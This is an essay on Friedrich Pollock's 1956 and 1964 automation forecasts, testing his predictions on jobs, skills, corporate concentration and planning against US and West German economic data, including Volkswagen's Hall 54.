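# Friedrich Pollock's 1956 automation forecasts: how they held up and what they add to AI debates

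## What Pollock forecast in 1956 and revised in 1964

Friedrich Pollock (1894–1970) was a German economist who co-founded the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, home of the left-wing philosophers and social scientists known as the Frankfurt School. In 1956 he published a book on automation, by which he meant production in which machines also run and check other machines. A heavily revised edition followed in 1964. Pollock expected automation to put large numbers of people out of work, wipe out many occupations and concentrate power in big firms and the small group that directs them. He thought that only a planned economy could handle the consequences rationally. Most of these forecasts were conditional on governments leaving automation to the market, so any test of them has to check whether governments did so as well as what happened.

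Pollock had studied planning long before he studied automatic machines. He came from a family of industrialists, and in 1923 he took his doctorate with a thesis on Marx's theory of money and helped to found the Institute, according to Jacobin's *Friedrich Pollock Is a Crucial Guide to the Rise of Automation* (2023). In 1927 he visited the Soviet Union and gathered material for a book on its first ten years of economic planning. The historian Rolf Wiggershaus, whose sketch of Pollock appears in The Charnel-House's *On the work of Friedrich Pollock*, found the book sober in style but sympathetic, because Pollock showed how absurdly inadequate the early plans were and still admired the "heroes and martyrs of the planned economy". The Nazi seizure of power drove him into exile, and from 1934 he lived in New York. There he advised American war agencies and in 1941 set out his theory of state capitalism,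 an economy in which political command replaces the market as the main coordinator while private ownership may remain. He moved back to Frankfurt in 1950 and became professor of economics and sociology there in 1951. His first biographer, Lenhard (2024), calls him the Frankfurt School's éminence grise in *Friedrich Pollock*.

### The book and its editions

The automation study began as a paper in *Sociologica*, a volume of essays that the Institute published in 1955 for the sixtieth birthday of Max Horkheimer, its leading figure and Pollock's friend since their teens. Pollock expanded the paper into a book, *Automation* (1956), the fifth volume in the Institute's sociology series. Translations appeared in Italian in 1956, in French and English in 1957, and in Japanese in 1958. W. O. Henderson and W. H. Chaloner translated the English edition. The sociologist of work Georges Friedmann wrote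 a preface to the French edition, *L'Automation* (1957), and Pollock later disagreed with him on an important point. The economist Edgar Salin (1958) reviewed the book in the *Weltwirtschaftliches Archiv*, a journal of the world-economy institute in Kiel.

The publisher described the new German edition of *Automation* (1964) as completely revised and up to date. It labeled the copies as the seventh to eleventh thousand, which implies that about six thousand had already been printed in German.

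Pollock's evidence was mostly American, with a few remarks on Western Europe and the Soviet Union. One part of the original study covers developments up to the end of 1954, and another covers 1955. He set out other people's opinions next to his own and was wary of prophecy. The Charnel-House, a blog on the history of the left, calls his work a "workmanlike survey" of existing studies and adds that Pollock never mentions Marx by name, although he uses Marx's concepts, including "relative surplus population". Even in the United States he had trouble getting facts. Employers kept quiet about how much labour a given machine saved because they feared how their workers would react. Pollock needed those figures to assess the effect on employment, and without them he had to argue from the logic of the technology more than he would have liked.

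### What he meant by automation

Writers in the mid-1950s disagreed about whether automation was new. Some said the word was only a new name for mechanization, the replacement of muscle and of single hand operations, and should be dropped. Others said the new element was one machine controlling another. A third group went further and said that machines had taken over the direction and control that the human brain used to provide.

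Pollock offered his own definition, with many reservations, and called it provisional. He described automation as a technique of industrial production joined to a method of gathering and handling data, in use since the Second World War. Its aim was for machines to perform every function people had performed until then, including controlling the machines themselves. He added that this happens within economic limits. A task that a machine could do will stay with a person as long as the person is cheaper.

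Automation differs from mechanization in that it also takes over the job of minding the machine. A power loom does the work of the weaver's arms, but somebody still has to watch for broken threads and fix them. An automatic system measures its own output, compares it with a target and corrects the error, which engineers call feedback. Pollock traced this technique partly to Norbert Wiener's wartime device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

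In 1956 Pollock could not imagine people losing their monopoly on designing new machines, maintaining existing ones and supervising at least the most important control stations. In the 1964 edition he reprinted that passage but then retracted it. He wrote that computers had begun to design machines. In the fully automatic factory, which he regarded as already achieved, computers and their auxiliary equipment handled maintenance and many of the control posts. He thought the change that automation forced on the economy and society, rather than the hardware alone, would make it a new industrial revolution.

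### The four forecasts

1. Automation will displace workers faster than new work appears for them, and a growing army of unemployed will form.
2. Many occupations will disappear, the people whom an employer cannot easily replace will become fewer, and much of the remaining work will lose its meaning.
3. Large firms will become larger and combine with one another, and the people at the top will gain power.
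4. Economic instability will push governments, however reluctantly, towards central planning, which is also the only rational way to manage automation.

The first three share the same condition, that businesses introduce automation wherever it gives them a private advantage, whatever the social effects, and governments trust the market to sort out the rest. Pollock compared people who act like this to the sorcerer's apprentice, except that no kindly sorcerer would come home in time.

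Pollock expected automation to cause technological unemployment once it had spread much further. This is joblessness that arises because labour-saving methods spread faster than new work for the people they displace. He knew that in the mid-1950s workers who lost their jobs to automatic equipment were finding others, in the same firm or elsewhere, and that the growing electronics industry was hiring. American trade unions were already preparing for technological unemployment. They wanted the state and the employer to take responsibility for each displaced worker, and they asked for gradual retirement of older workers, public works and shorter hours at the same pay. Pollock declined to say which of these measures would help most, because that would depend on how far governments and firms went with each one, how they combined them, and the economic and political situation in America and the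 world.

By 1964 Pollock was more definite, writing that all the recent studies showed automation added substantially to the displacement that older kinds of mechanization and rationalization were causing anyway. He also warned, more severely than before, that leaving these forces to the market might destroy productive capacity on a far larger scale than the depression of the 1930s.

His second forecast follows from the definition. If machines take over doing the work and then checking it, the remaining jobs divide into a small number that need a particular person and a large number that anyone could fill. Pollock expected the small group to keep shrinking. In the 1950s he had also hoped that automation might spare people soul-destroying drudgery, but the revised edition is much gloomier. In it he found that automatic production could make both factory and office work emptier. People would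 find less satisfaction in their work, stop caring about anything outside their narrowest interests and live for the distraction of the moment. He thought this would also make them easier to manipulate.

Pollock argued that automation sped up an existing trend towards bigger enterprises, cartels and trusts. He linked this to overcapacity, which he considered technically unavoidable. As in any industry with heavy fixed costs, an automatic plant costs nearly as much idle as running, so its owner wants to run it at full capacity, and if every owner does so, the industry produces more than it can sell. He also argued that the people in charge gain power, because fewer of them are irreplaceable, which makes each of those more important, and because the computer gives them a better instrument of control than any earlier management had. He thought automation could not be reversed, since only the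 most technically advanced country stands a chance in an arms race.

### The quarrel over the long run

Economists' standard reply to the first forecast was compensation theory, the claim that machines create as many jobs as they remove. In this theory, cheaper production lowers prices, which leaves people with more to spend, and the extra spending, together with new products, creates jobs for the workers the machines displaced.

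Pollock conceded more to this theory than his reputation suggests. He did not claim that automation would leave people permanently without work. In 1964 he wrote that the market might well re-employ the displaced in the long run and raise the general standard of living, provided it was supported by the social and economic policies that practically every industrial state by then regarded as unavoidable. Nobody seriously doubted this, but he rejected the way people used the long run in their arguments.

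Some invented figures show why. Suppose automation displaces 200,000 workers a year and each needs three years to find a new job. They all find one eventually, so the compensation theory is correct, but 600,000 people are out of work at any time while the process continues, and they buy less while unemployed. Pollock quoted a saying of the time that machines could now do everything people do in the economy except buy the products. He added that in certain phases of technical progress, machines tend to deprive a great many people of purchasing power for a long time.

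Pollock's political objection is the more original of the two. The optimists were confident because earlier waves of machinery in American economic history had ended well. Pollock answered that this history looks like smooth progress in retrospect because the people harmed by those waves had been neither willing nor able to resist effectively. He argued that workers in the 1960s might not be as patient, and might refuse to endure years of hardship on the promise of a better equilibrium later.

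This makes the forecast more plausible but harder to test. Pollock gave no year by which the unemployment would arrive, and he did not say how long "a long time" was. Full employment two decades later would not refute him, because he had allowed for it. Low unemployment throughout the spread of automation would count against him, but a defender could always credit government policy and say that the condition had never held. Pollock himself observed that no industrial state still relied on the classical market mechanism alone, so "left to the market" was a matter of degree, and he never said how much intervention would make the forecast no longer apply.

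### Planning, and what it might achieve

The fourth forecast combines a prediction with a recommendation. Pollock predicted that overcapacity would destabilize the economy and force governments to intervene more and more, until they ended up with central planning whether they wanted it or not. He recommended that they plan deliberately from the beginning, because in principle only a planned economy can cope rationally with the problems that automation creates. He noted in 1964 that he had written this second claim in 1955, so it was part of his original argument.

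Pollock was vague about what he meant by economic planning, which can range from setting targets and managing demand to directly commanding investment, output and employment. He set aside the questions of whether planning should be centralized and whether it should include a sort of artificial market to preserve as much consumer choice as possible. His examples were mild. He treated the national plans that a French government commission had been drawing up since 1946 as a model, and he cited with approval the American writer W. H. Ferry, who in 1962 wanted national planning that Congress would authorize and that would work mainly by persuasion.

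He was more specific about why planning had become feasible. The greatest obstacle to running an economy rationally for any purpose other than war had been that planners could not get the facts in time, and the task looked impossible if they also wanted to respect what consumers wished to buy. Pollock believed that the computer had overcome this obstacle. He admitted in a footnote, however, that the main difficulty with such plans was still a shortage of data, which a faster machine does not fix, so the computer may not have been a full answer to what he had seen in Moscow in 1927. He also pointed out that the largest corporations were already using computers to plan production and sales, and that their decisions were coming to resemble those of a central planning office.

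Pollock also drew on Arnold Tustin, an engineer in Birmingham who built on the economics of Keynes. Tustin treated the economy as a feedback system and argued that formulas could keep it in balance by correcting each swing while it was still small. Pollock liked the idea but cautioned that the formulas would work only if society was determined to act on them, which would mean switching off much of the market's self-regulation.

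Pollock expected large benefits from a planned introduction of automation. It could end economic want worldwide fairly quickly, to an extent previously considered utopian, and free workers for tasks that had gone undone for lack of labour. Working hours would fall, and a society that put cultural aims first would ensure that people could do something worthwhile with their free time. He ended the revised edition with the hope that a comprehensive long-term programme might fit automation into a free society and make the second industrial revolution the pacemaker of a reasonable social order.

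### Computers and the end of freedom

Computers became more central to Pollock's thinking between the two editions. He contributed an essay on their effects in highly industrialized society, *Die sozialen und ökonomischen Auswirkungen der Anwendung des Elektronenrechners* (1963), to a volume for the sixtieth birthday of his colleague Theodor W. Adorno. In the 1964 edition, he considers whether computers can think and what they might do to democracy.

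Pollock considered the first question rather idle, since the answer depends on the definition of thinking. Computers could carry out operations closely related to human thought. One of them, the JOHNIAC, had derived 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. He thought the usual objection, that a computer does only what its programmer tells it, was true only in the most superficial sense, because people too can do only what talent, schooling and experience have equipped them for. He explained "learning machines" with the game of draughts. A computer that stores only the rules and a stock of good moves will keep making the same mistakes. If it also records every game and has instructions to avoid moves that led to defeat, it improves. Wiener had reported that one such machine regularly beat the person who had programmed it.

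Pollock was too trusting in places. He repeated a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Pollock argued, however, that machines have no consciousness and therefore no will, so only people can set their goals. He thought the computer would remain a dangerous tool in human hands, however far it developed.

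Pollock's chief example of the danger was the American presidential election of 1960. Researchers working for the Democratic Party, in a project named Simulmatics, built a mathematical model of the electorate from old opinion surveys, sorted voters into types and used a computer to estimate how each type would react to a given campaign theme. Unlike an ordinary poll, which records opinion at one moment, the simulation could estimate how opinion would shift if a new issue came up. The campaign urgently wanted such an estimate for religion, because John F. Kennedy was a Catholic. According to the model, Kennedy would lose certain groups of voters over his faith in any case and win others, so he had nothing to gain by avoiding the subject. After the election the researchers compared the simulation with how people had voted on the religious issue. Pollock gives the correlation as 0.83, where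 1 would be perfect agreement.

He called this the breakthrough to a "governing machine", a term that went back to Père Dubarle, a French Dominican friar who in 1948 had imagined a computer that would tell a government which measures gave it the best chance of reaching its aims. Pollock expected parties to offer voters whatever image and programme appealed to them at the moment, and an industrial process to replace the demagogue's intuition, which was still a kind of handicraft. One issue in one election is thin evidence for this, particularly as the researchers themselves said that they could not tell whether their reports had influenced the campaign. Pollock considered the objection that every party with enough money could buy the same technique and the effects would cancel out, but it did not change his mind. He thought that voters knew too little about complicated questions to defend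 themselves, and that sooner or later a totalitarian group might gain sole control of the machine. Such a group would not need a propaganda minister of genius, and its rule could surpass that of Orwell's Big Brother.

Pollock nevertheless denied that personal freedom had to perish. He thought the outcome depended on whether people consciously used automation for human welfare, and he disagreed with Friedmann about whether they would resist its harms. Friedmann expected no resistance from the great majority whose role is to obey, because they had grown used to their place in the system and become too apathetic. Pollock replied that people in the large industrial countries would fight bitterly against years of hardship, whatever economists told them about the long run. He suspected that some employers had begun to talk about social responsibility because they sensed this. Yet a page earlier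 he had described a population sunk in distraction and ever easier to manipulate, and he did not explain how people could be as apathetic as he warned and still resist as he hoped.

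## The forecast on jobs and skills, tested against the record

Employment equals output divided by output per worker. Take an industry with 1,000 jobs in which output per worker rises by 3% a year for ten years. If output grows by 4% a year, the industry ends the decade with about 1,101 jobs. If output grows by only 2%, it ends with about 907. Pollock's first forecast, that automation would displace workers faster than new work appeared for them, therefore depends on the growth of both output and output per worker. The impressive machines in the newspapers of his day were evidence only about output per worker.

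For a whole country, unemployment also depends on labour force growth and changes in working hours. It holds steady when output growth equals productivity growth plus labour force growth, minus any fall in hours. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show what causes what. Cheaper production may raise sales, as compensation theory holds, but weak sales may also discourage firms from buying machines.

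### The scare of 1958–64

American unemployment rose from 2.9% in 1953 to 6.8% in 1958 and was still 6.7% in 1961, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*. Factories employed 15.8 million people in June 1956 and 15.6 million in June 1963, according to the bureau's payroll figures. Many people blamed automation, and in August 1964 Congress set up a commission to investigate.

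By then the problem was already shrinking. Unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969. Between February 1961 and August 1969 American manufacturing added 4 million jobs, an increase of 27%.

West Germany had an automation scare, but not the unemployment that people feared. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler 2014) reproduces the cover of *Der Spiegel* from April 1, 1964, which showed a many-armed robot kicking a small, helpless man out of its way. The official unemployment rate that year was 0.8%, down from 4.4% in 1956, and employers were recruiting workers from Italy and Turkey because they could not find enough at home.

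The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commission's 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. They agreed that productivity was growing faster than before. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965, though by only 2.5% without farming. The members called this a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

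They attributed unemployment to slow growth in output. Output had grown by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% from 1953 to 1960, just as the labour force began to grow faster. They estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising, and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

Their best evidence came from the period after the tax cut of early 1964. If automation had made unskilled people unemployable, extra spending should have created vacancies they could not fill. Instead, unemployment in 1965 fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission pictured job seekers in a queue, with the people employers liked best at the front. When demand rises, employers hire from further back. Training can move somebody up the queue,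 but it does not by itself change how many people employers hire.

Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, had made a similar case in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He complained that people argued about automation by citing impressive machines instead of totals. Federal agencies were among the heaviest users of computers, yet a survey of 1,325,000 of their employees found that computers had displaced only 1,628 over three years. Most of them moved to other posts at the same level, and no more than 2% lost their jobs. Bell attributed this to the government's growth. The same computers in a shrinking organization would have put more people out of work.

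The commission acknowledged that displacement hurt people. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and the commission wrote that too many of those who left "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed, but 14.1 million were out of work at some time during the year. These figures fit Pollock's complaint that economists passed too quickly over the years before the economy reached a new equilibrium.

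### The case that something else hid the displacement

The economist Ben Seligman argued in Commentary in 1964 that the employment totals hid the damage. Non-farm employment had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963. Government hiring accounted for 46% of the growth, government purchases for 19%, non-profit institutions for 16% and part-time private jobs for 14%. Full-time jobs that private industry had created by its own efforts made up the remaining 5%, or about 215,000 jobs in six years. Seligman added that displaced car workers usually lacked the skills for the new government jobs.

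This shows how much the labour market depended on public spending, but Seligman's dates make industry look weaker than it was, because they run from near the top of one boom to the middle of an incomplete recovery. He also predicted that tax cuts would do little for the hard-core unemployed and that mature industries such as cars and steel were unlikely to expand enough to take people back. Within two years, unemployment among the least educated had fallen rapidly, which counts against the first prediction. The boom of the later 1960s does not refute his point about government, because the Vietnam War helped to drive that boom.

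Paul Mattick, a German-born Marxist who had settled in America, doubted that automation was the main cause of unemployment. In *The Economics of Cybernation*, Mattick (1962) pointed out that machines had always displaced workers, yet the workforce had kept growing. If displaced people could no longer find other jobs, the reason might be that firms were investing too little. Government could fill the gap, but it had to take the money from the private economy through taxes, borrowing and inflation, which reduced profits and discouraged investment further. He also thought profitability would limit automation, since a firm will not scrap working equipment unless replacing it pays.

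Mattick expected American unemployment to keep growing and Western Europe to follow eventually. He was wrong about America in the 1960s, but his guess about Europe looks much better, as West German unemployment rose from 0.7% in 1966 to 9.1% in 1983. If slow investment explains that rise, however, the rise is poor evidence for Pollock's forecast.

Wassily Leontief raised a more basic difficulty when he reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He argued that extra demand creates work only while employers still need workers to meet it, and he used horses as an example. America had some 20 million horses in 1910, and their numbers had been rising for as long as anyone had counted. A commission on horse employment could have projected further growth and, once jobs began to disappear, recommended tax cuts and more government spending. But cars, lorries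 and tractors were replacing the horses, and no amount of spending could have saved their jobs. Farm output per horse would have soared as the horses disappeared. Leontief also thought the commission had avoided the question of how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

### Employment from the 1950s to 2010

American employers went on needing people. The table combines the two official series, with manufacturing jobs counted in June of each year.

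| Year | People employed (millions) | Employed share of people aged 16 and over | Unemployment rate | Manufacturing jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 63.8 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 15.8 |
| 1966 | 72.9 | 56.9% | 3.8% | 17.7 |
| 1979 | 98.8 | 59.9% | 5.8% | 19.6 |
| 1989 | 117.3 | 63.0% | 5.3% | 18.0 |
| 2000 | 136.9 | 64.4% | 4.0% | 17.3 |
| 2010 | 139.1 | 58.5% | 9.6% | 11.5 |

Employment more than doubled in 54 years, and until 2000 it grew faster than the population, largely because more women took paid jobs. Unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975, 9.7% in 1982 and 9.6% in 2010, but it fell again after each recession. In 2000, after nearly half a century of computers, the rate was about the same as in 1956.

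The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez 2018) summarizes research suggesting that factory closures and layoffs since 1980 probably contributed to a decline in the share of people of prime working age who have or seek a job. The unemployment figures may therefore omit some of the displacement that Seligman looked for.

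The commission's forecast of total jobs was close. It projected that employment would grow by 26% between 1964 and 1975, and by the official count it grew by 24%. The commission also assumed 3% unemployment, but the rate in 1975 was 8.5%, during a severe recession. It had hedged by writing that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be at fault, not technology. That claim is as hard to test as Pollock's condition that governments leave automation to the market.

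West Germany's record is closer to what Pollock feared. Total employment rose slowly, from about 26 million in 1960 to more than 28 million in 1990, but unemployment also rose, from 0.7% in 1970 to 4.7% in 1975 and 9.1% in 1983. By 1990 it had fallen only to 7.2%, and in reunified Germany it passed 11% in 2005. Yet the rise began with the recession that followed the 1973 oil crisis, long after Pollock had declared the fully automatic factory an accomplished fact.

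Shorter hours absorbed part of the gain in productivity. By the commission's figures, the average American worked 2,662 hours in 1909, 2,065 in 1956 and 1,999 in 1964. The American working week kept shrinking slowly after that, partly because part-time jobs multiplied. West Germans cut their hours much further, from more than 2,000 a year in 1960 to fewer than 1,600 in 1990, and the metalworkers' union struck in 1984 for a 35-hour week. If hours had stayed at their 1960 level, West German employers would have needed far fewer people to produce the output of 1990. Shorter hours, which the unions of the 1950s had asked for, therefore helped keep West Germans employed.

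### Why factories lost workers while the economy gained them

Manufacturing's share of American non-farm jobs fell from 32% in 1948 to 8% in 2017, according to *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018). The number of factory workers grew for the first three decades of that period, but more slowly than the number of other workers.

The division at the start of this section shows how both things can happen. Imagine an economy with 30 factory workers and 70 service workers. Factory productivity grows by 3% a year but factory output by only 2%, since people who own a refrigerator do not buy a second one just because it is cheap. Service productivity grows by 1% a year and service output by 3%, because richer people want more health care, schooling and restaurant meals. After 20 years there are about 25 factory workers, a sixth fewer than at the start, and about 104 service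 workers, so total employment has grown by more than a quarter.

America in the 1980s looked much like this. Plunkert (1990) reported in *The 1980's* that some manufacturing and mining industries regained their earlier production with fewer workers, while others never recovered from the two recessions at the start of the decade. A quarter of new service jobs were in business or health services. Many of the new jobs were also new kinds of work. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), writing for an MIT task force, found that more than 60% of the jobs Americans did in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

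American manufacturing employment fell by 12% in the 21 years to 2000 and by another third in the next ten. Economists have tried to estimate how much of this decline robots caused. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compares 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. It measures each zone's exposure to robots by the industries the zone started with and how quickly those industries adopted robots. To separate the effect of robots from other American troubles, it uses the pace of adoption in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

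That implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs, at a time when American factories lost about 3.9 million. Robots are only one form of automation, so the total effect could be larger. The national figure also depends on assumptions about trade between zones, because comparing zones directly shows only how they did relative to each other. In Germany, which used many more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about two jobs and that growth in services made up for the loss. Factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

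Trade eliminated more American jobs than robots did. Acemoglu and four colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, counting jobs at suppliers and local businesses as well as factories. The timing also points to trade, since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, whereas industrial robots had been spreading for decades.

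Aaron Benanav puts both findings into a longer history in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He argues that believers in automation have misread the division. Industrial jobs disappeared because output growth slowed, which happened because too many countries had built up manufacturing for the same world market. Productivity growth looked fast only next to stagnating output. Services could not fully replace industry as a source of growth, so many displaced workers ended up in insecure, badly paid work instead of unemployment.

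American figures support him on the main point. Manufacturing output was at least 5% higher in 2018 than in 2000, according to Hernandez, an increase of only about 0.3% a year. Combined with the fall in employment, this implies that output per worker rose by roughly 2% a year. That is slower than the 2.6% a year the 1966 commission measured in postwar manufacturing, when factories were hiring. Factory jobs could disappear without automation speeding up because output had almost stopped growing. Benanav's argument is harder to separate from the trade account, since overcapacity abroad affects American factories through cheap imports. His argument also revives Pollock's worry about overcapacity, although Pollock thought automation would cause it.

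### Hall 54

Volkswagen's Hall 54 in Wolfsburg shows how far factory automation had got by the 1980s. The company opened it in 1983 to automate final assembly, the stage at which workers fit the engine, pipes, wheels and hundreds of other parts into a painted body. Managers had visited Japan and become convinced that robots explained the success of Japanese carmakers. According to Heßler, less than 5% of final assembly worldwide was automatic in the early 1980s, and Volkswagen reached 25% in Hall 54. A central computer directed robots that put in the engine and gearbox, bent the brake pipes into place, screwed on the exhaust, laid the spare wheel in the boot and shut the tailgate. The hall needed 4,000 workers instead of 5,000.

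Managers expected hardly any faults, but the lines stopped constantly, and production engineers called the place *Hölle 54*, or Hell 54. The robots could work only if every part fitted to within a tenth of a millimetre, and parts from the press shop and body shop often did not. A person would throw away a badly cut screw and take another, but the robot drove it in. A sensor then registered the fault, a red lamp lit up and the line stayed stopped until somebody found out what had gone wrong.

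Pollock had defined automation by the machine's ability to check itself. The robots in Hall 54 met that definition only in part, because they could detect an error but not judge its cause or correct it. By 1986 Volkswagen had automated 90% of the work in its press shop, 80% in the body shop and about 40% in the paint shop, but final assembly stayed at 25%. The company decided that simpler solutions requiring less capital made more sense than more advanced sensors. Fiat and General Motors had similar disappointments. When Heßler toured Hall 54 in 2014, the guide said that about 30% of the work there was automated.

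### What happened to skills

The staffing of Hall 54 also tests Pollock's second forecast, that automation would leave a shrinking group of people whom employers could not easily replace and a growing mass whom they could. Volkswagen trained 85 workers for a year and a half to run the lines and diagnose faults, and another 130 maintained and repaired the robots. A further 60 only placed parts for the robots to pick up, and the works council objected because the work was so simple. Some of the people tending the robots were therefore easy to replace, but skilled workers outnumbered them by more than three to one.

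The same was broadly true of the American economy at first. The commission found that professional and technical workers rose from 6.6% of the workforce in 1947 to 12.2% in 1964, while manual workers fell from 41% to 36%. It warned against reading too much into this shift, because many manual jobs demand great skill and many office jobs require very little.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a more exact account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) by sorting work by task instead of by schooling. Computers can follow explicit rules, so they replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They help people who solve problems and persuade others by giving them cheaper information. They have little effect on the work of cleaners or lorry drivers, which is easy for people but hard to write down as rules. Using official descriptions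 of American occupations from 1960 to 1998, the economists found that routine work declined fastest in industries that computerized fastest. They estimated that these shifts could explain about 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates after 1970.

Routine jobs tend to be middle-paid, so losing them should shrink the middle of the pay scale. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007), by Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, documented this pattern in Britain from 1975 to 1999. The best-paid and worst-paid occupations both gained employment share while the middle lost it, which economists call job polarization. Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons later found the same pattern in 16 Western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, the employment share of middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points, while that of high-paid occupations rose by nearly six and that of low-paid ones by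 nearly four. Imports and offshoring also removed middle-paid jobs, so technology does not account for the whole decline.

Pollock was right that many occupations would shrink and that the labour market would divide. He was wrong about the proportions, since the well-paid end grew more than the badly paid end. He also imagined that the work at the bottom would consist of attending to machines that had taken over everything interesting. Instead, most of the low-paid growth was in cleaning, serving, guarding and caring for people, which machines could not do. Figures on pay and employment cannot show whether such work is emptier than the assembly line.

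### The verdict on the two forecasts

As a forecast about the total number of jobs, Pollock's first prediction failed in the United States. West Germany's high unemployment after 1974 gives it some support, but slow growth explains more of that unemployment than rapid automation does. His defenders can fairly credit government policy for the low unemployment of the 1960s, but they then concede that ordinary policy could prevent what he feared.

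The forecast holds up better for factory jobs, allowing for the delay. American manufacturing employment kept rising for 23 years after Pollock's book appeared, then fell by about two fifths over the next 31. Automation was one cause of the fall, though after 2000 it probably mattered less than trade and stagnant output. Pollock was about half right on the quality of work. The workforce divided as he expected, but more people ended up in skilled jobs than he thought possible, and the clerks and machine operators in the middle lost the most.

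## The forecasts on corporate power and planning

Pollock's other two forecasts were about who would run the economy. He expected automation to strengthen large firms and their leaders, and then to push governments into central planning. These forecasts seem to conflict, because a government that plans investment takes decisions away from company directors. Pollock had already worked out how the two might fit together in his 1941 theory of state capitalism.

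Pollock described an economy in which the state decides how much to invest and what to produce. Prices and wages still exist, but officials set them to serve a general plan. Owners may keep their property and draw an income from it, but they can no longer decide how to use it, and power replaces profit as the main motive. Pollock thought such an economy could keep everybody employed, so the main question was who controlled the state. In the totalitarian form, party leaders, generals, officials and top managers rule for their own benefit, while in the democratic form the population controls them. He thought the two forms could not coexist, just as slave and free labour could not in America, a comparison that Harcourt quotes in *Rethinking Capitalism with Friedrich Pollock, Franz Neumann, and the Frankfurt School*.

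Franz Neumann, a lawyer and political scientist at the same Institute, disagreed. In *Behemoth* (1942), his study of Nazi Germany, he called "state capitalism" a contradiction in terms. German firms still invested for profit, and businessmen ran many of the cartels through which the regime controlled the economy, so its controls often strengthened the biggest companies. Neumann's objection matters for Pollock's later forecasts because a government can issue plans while private owners still make the decisions.

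### Did large firms gain ground?

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics that sort corporations into size bands to estimate the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations each year. That share rose from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018, while the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% by sales made 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. The table gives the average asset share of the top 1% in each decade.

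| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

Pollock said that automation would speed up an existing trend towards bigger firms, and the manufacturing figures are consistent with this. The share rose by 3 percentage points in the two decades before his book and by 15 in the next two. Some of the acceleration may come from a 1954 tax change that let a parent company file a joint return with subsidiaries if it owned at least 80% of them, instead of 95%. But Kwon and colleagues found rising concentration under each set of filing rules.

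The top 1% of American corporations grew from about 6,300 firms in 1950 to about 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of corporations rose from 629,000 to 5.8 million. The economists therefore also tracked a fixed number of firms, such as the 500 largest manufacturers, and found similar trends.

Other evidence from the 1970s and 1980s suggests the opposite. Carlsson (1988), in *The Evolution of Manufacturing Technology and Its Impact on Industrial Structure*, found that the average American metalworking company had 13% fewer employees in 1982 than in 1972, because the number of companies rose by 29% while employment in the industry grew by 11%. Over roughly the same years the average metalworking plant shrank by 41% in Britain, 17% in Japan and 10% in West Germany, and grew only in Sweden. The 500 largest American industrial companies employed the equivalent of 79% of the manufacturing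 workforce in 1975 and 72% a decade later. The fall is clear, although both figures look too high, probably because the companies' totals include workers abroad.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. An automated firm can own more machinery and employ fewer people, so its share of assets may rise while its share of jobs falls. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 500 companies' share of manufacturing sales also fell, from 89% in 1980 to 77% in 1985. Carlsson's figures also come from a period when concentration was rising more slowly in manufacturing than before, and the fastest growth had moved to shops and services.

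### Was automation the cause?

Pollock argued that automatic plants have heavy fixed costs, which favour firms large enough to spread them over many sales. In an earlier draft of their study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and at about the same time as that investment. In another version, they linked rising concentration to higher fixed costs and judged that economies of scale fitted the long-run trend. This supports Pollock's reasoning, though research and office computers are a much broader category than automatic factories. Industries that became more concentrated expanded their output faster than others, whereas Pollock expected overcapacity to drive firms together.

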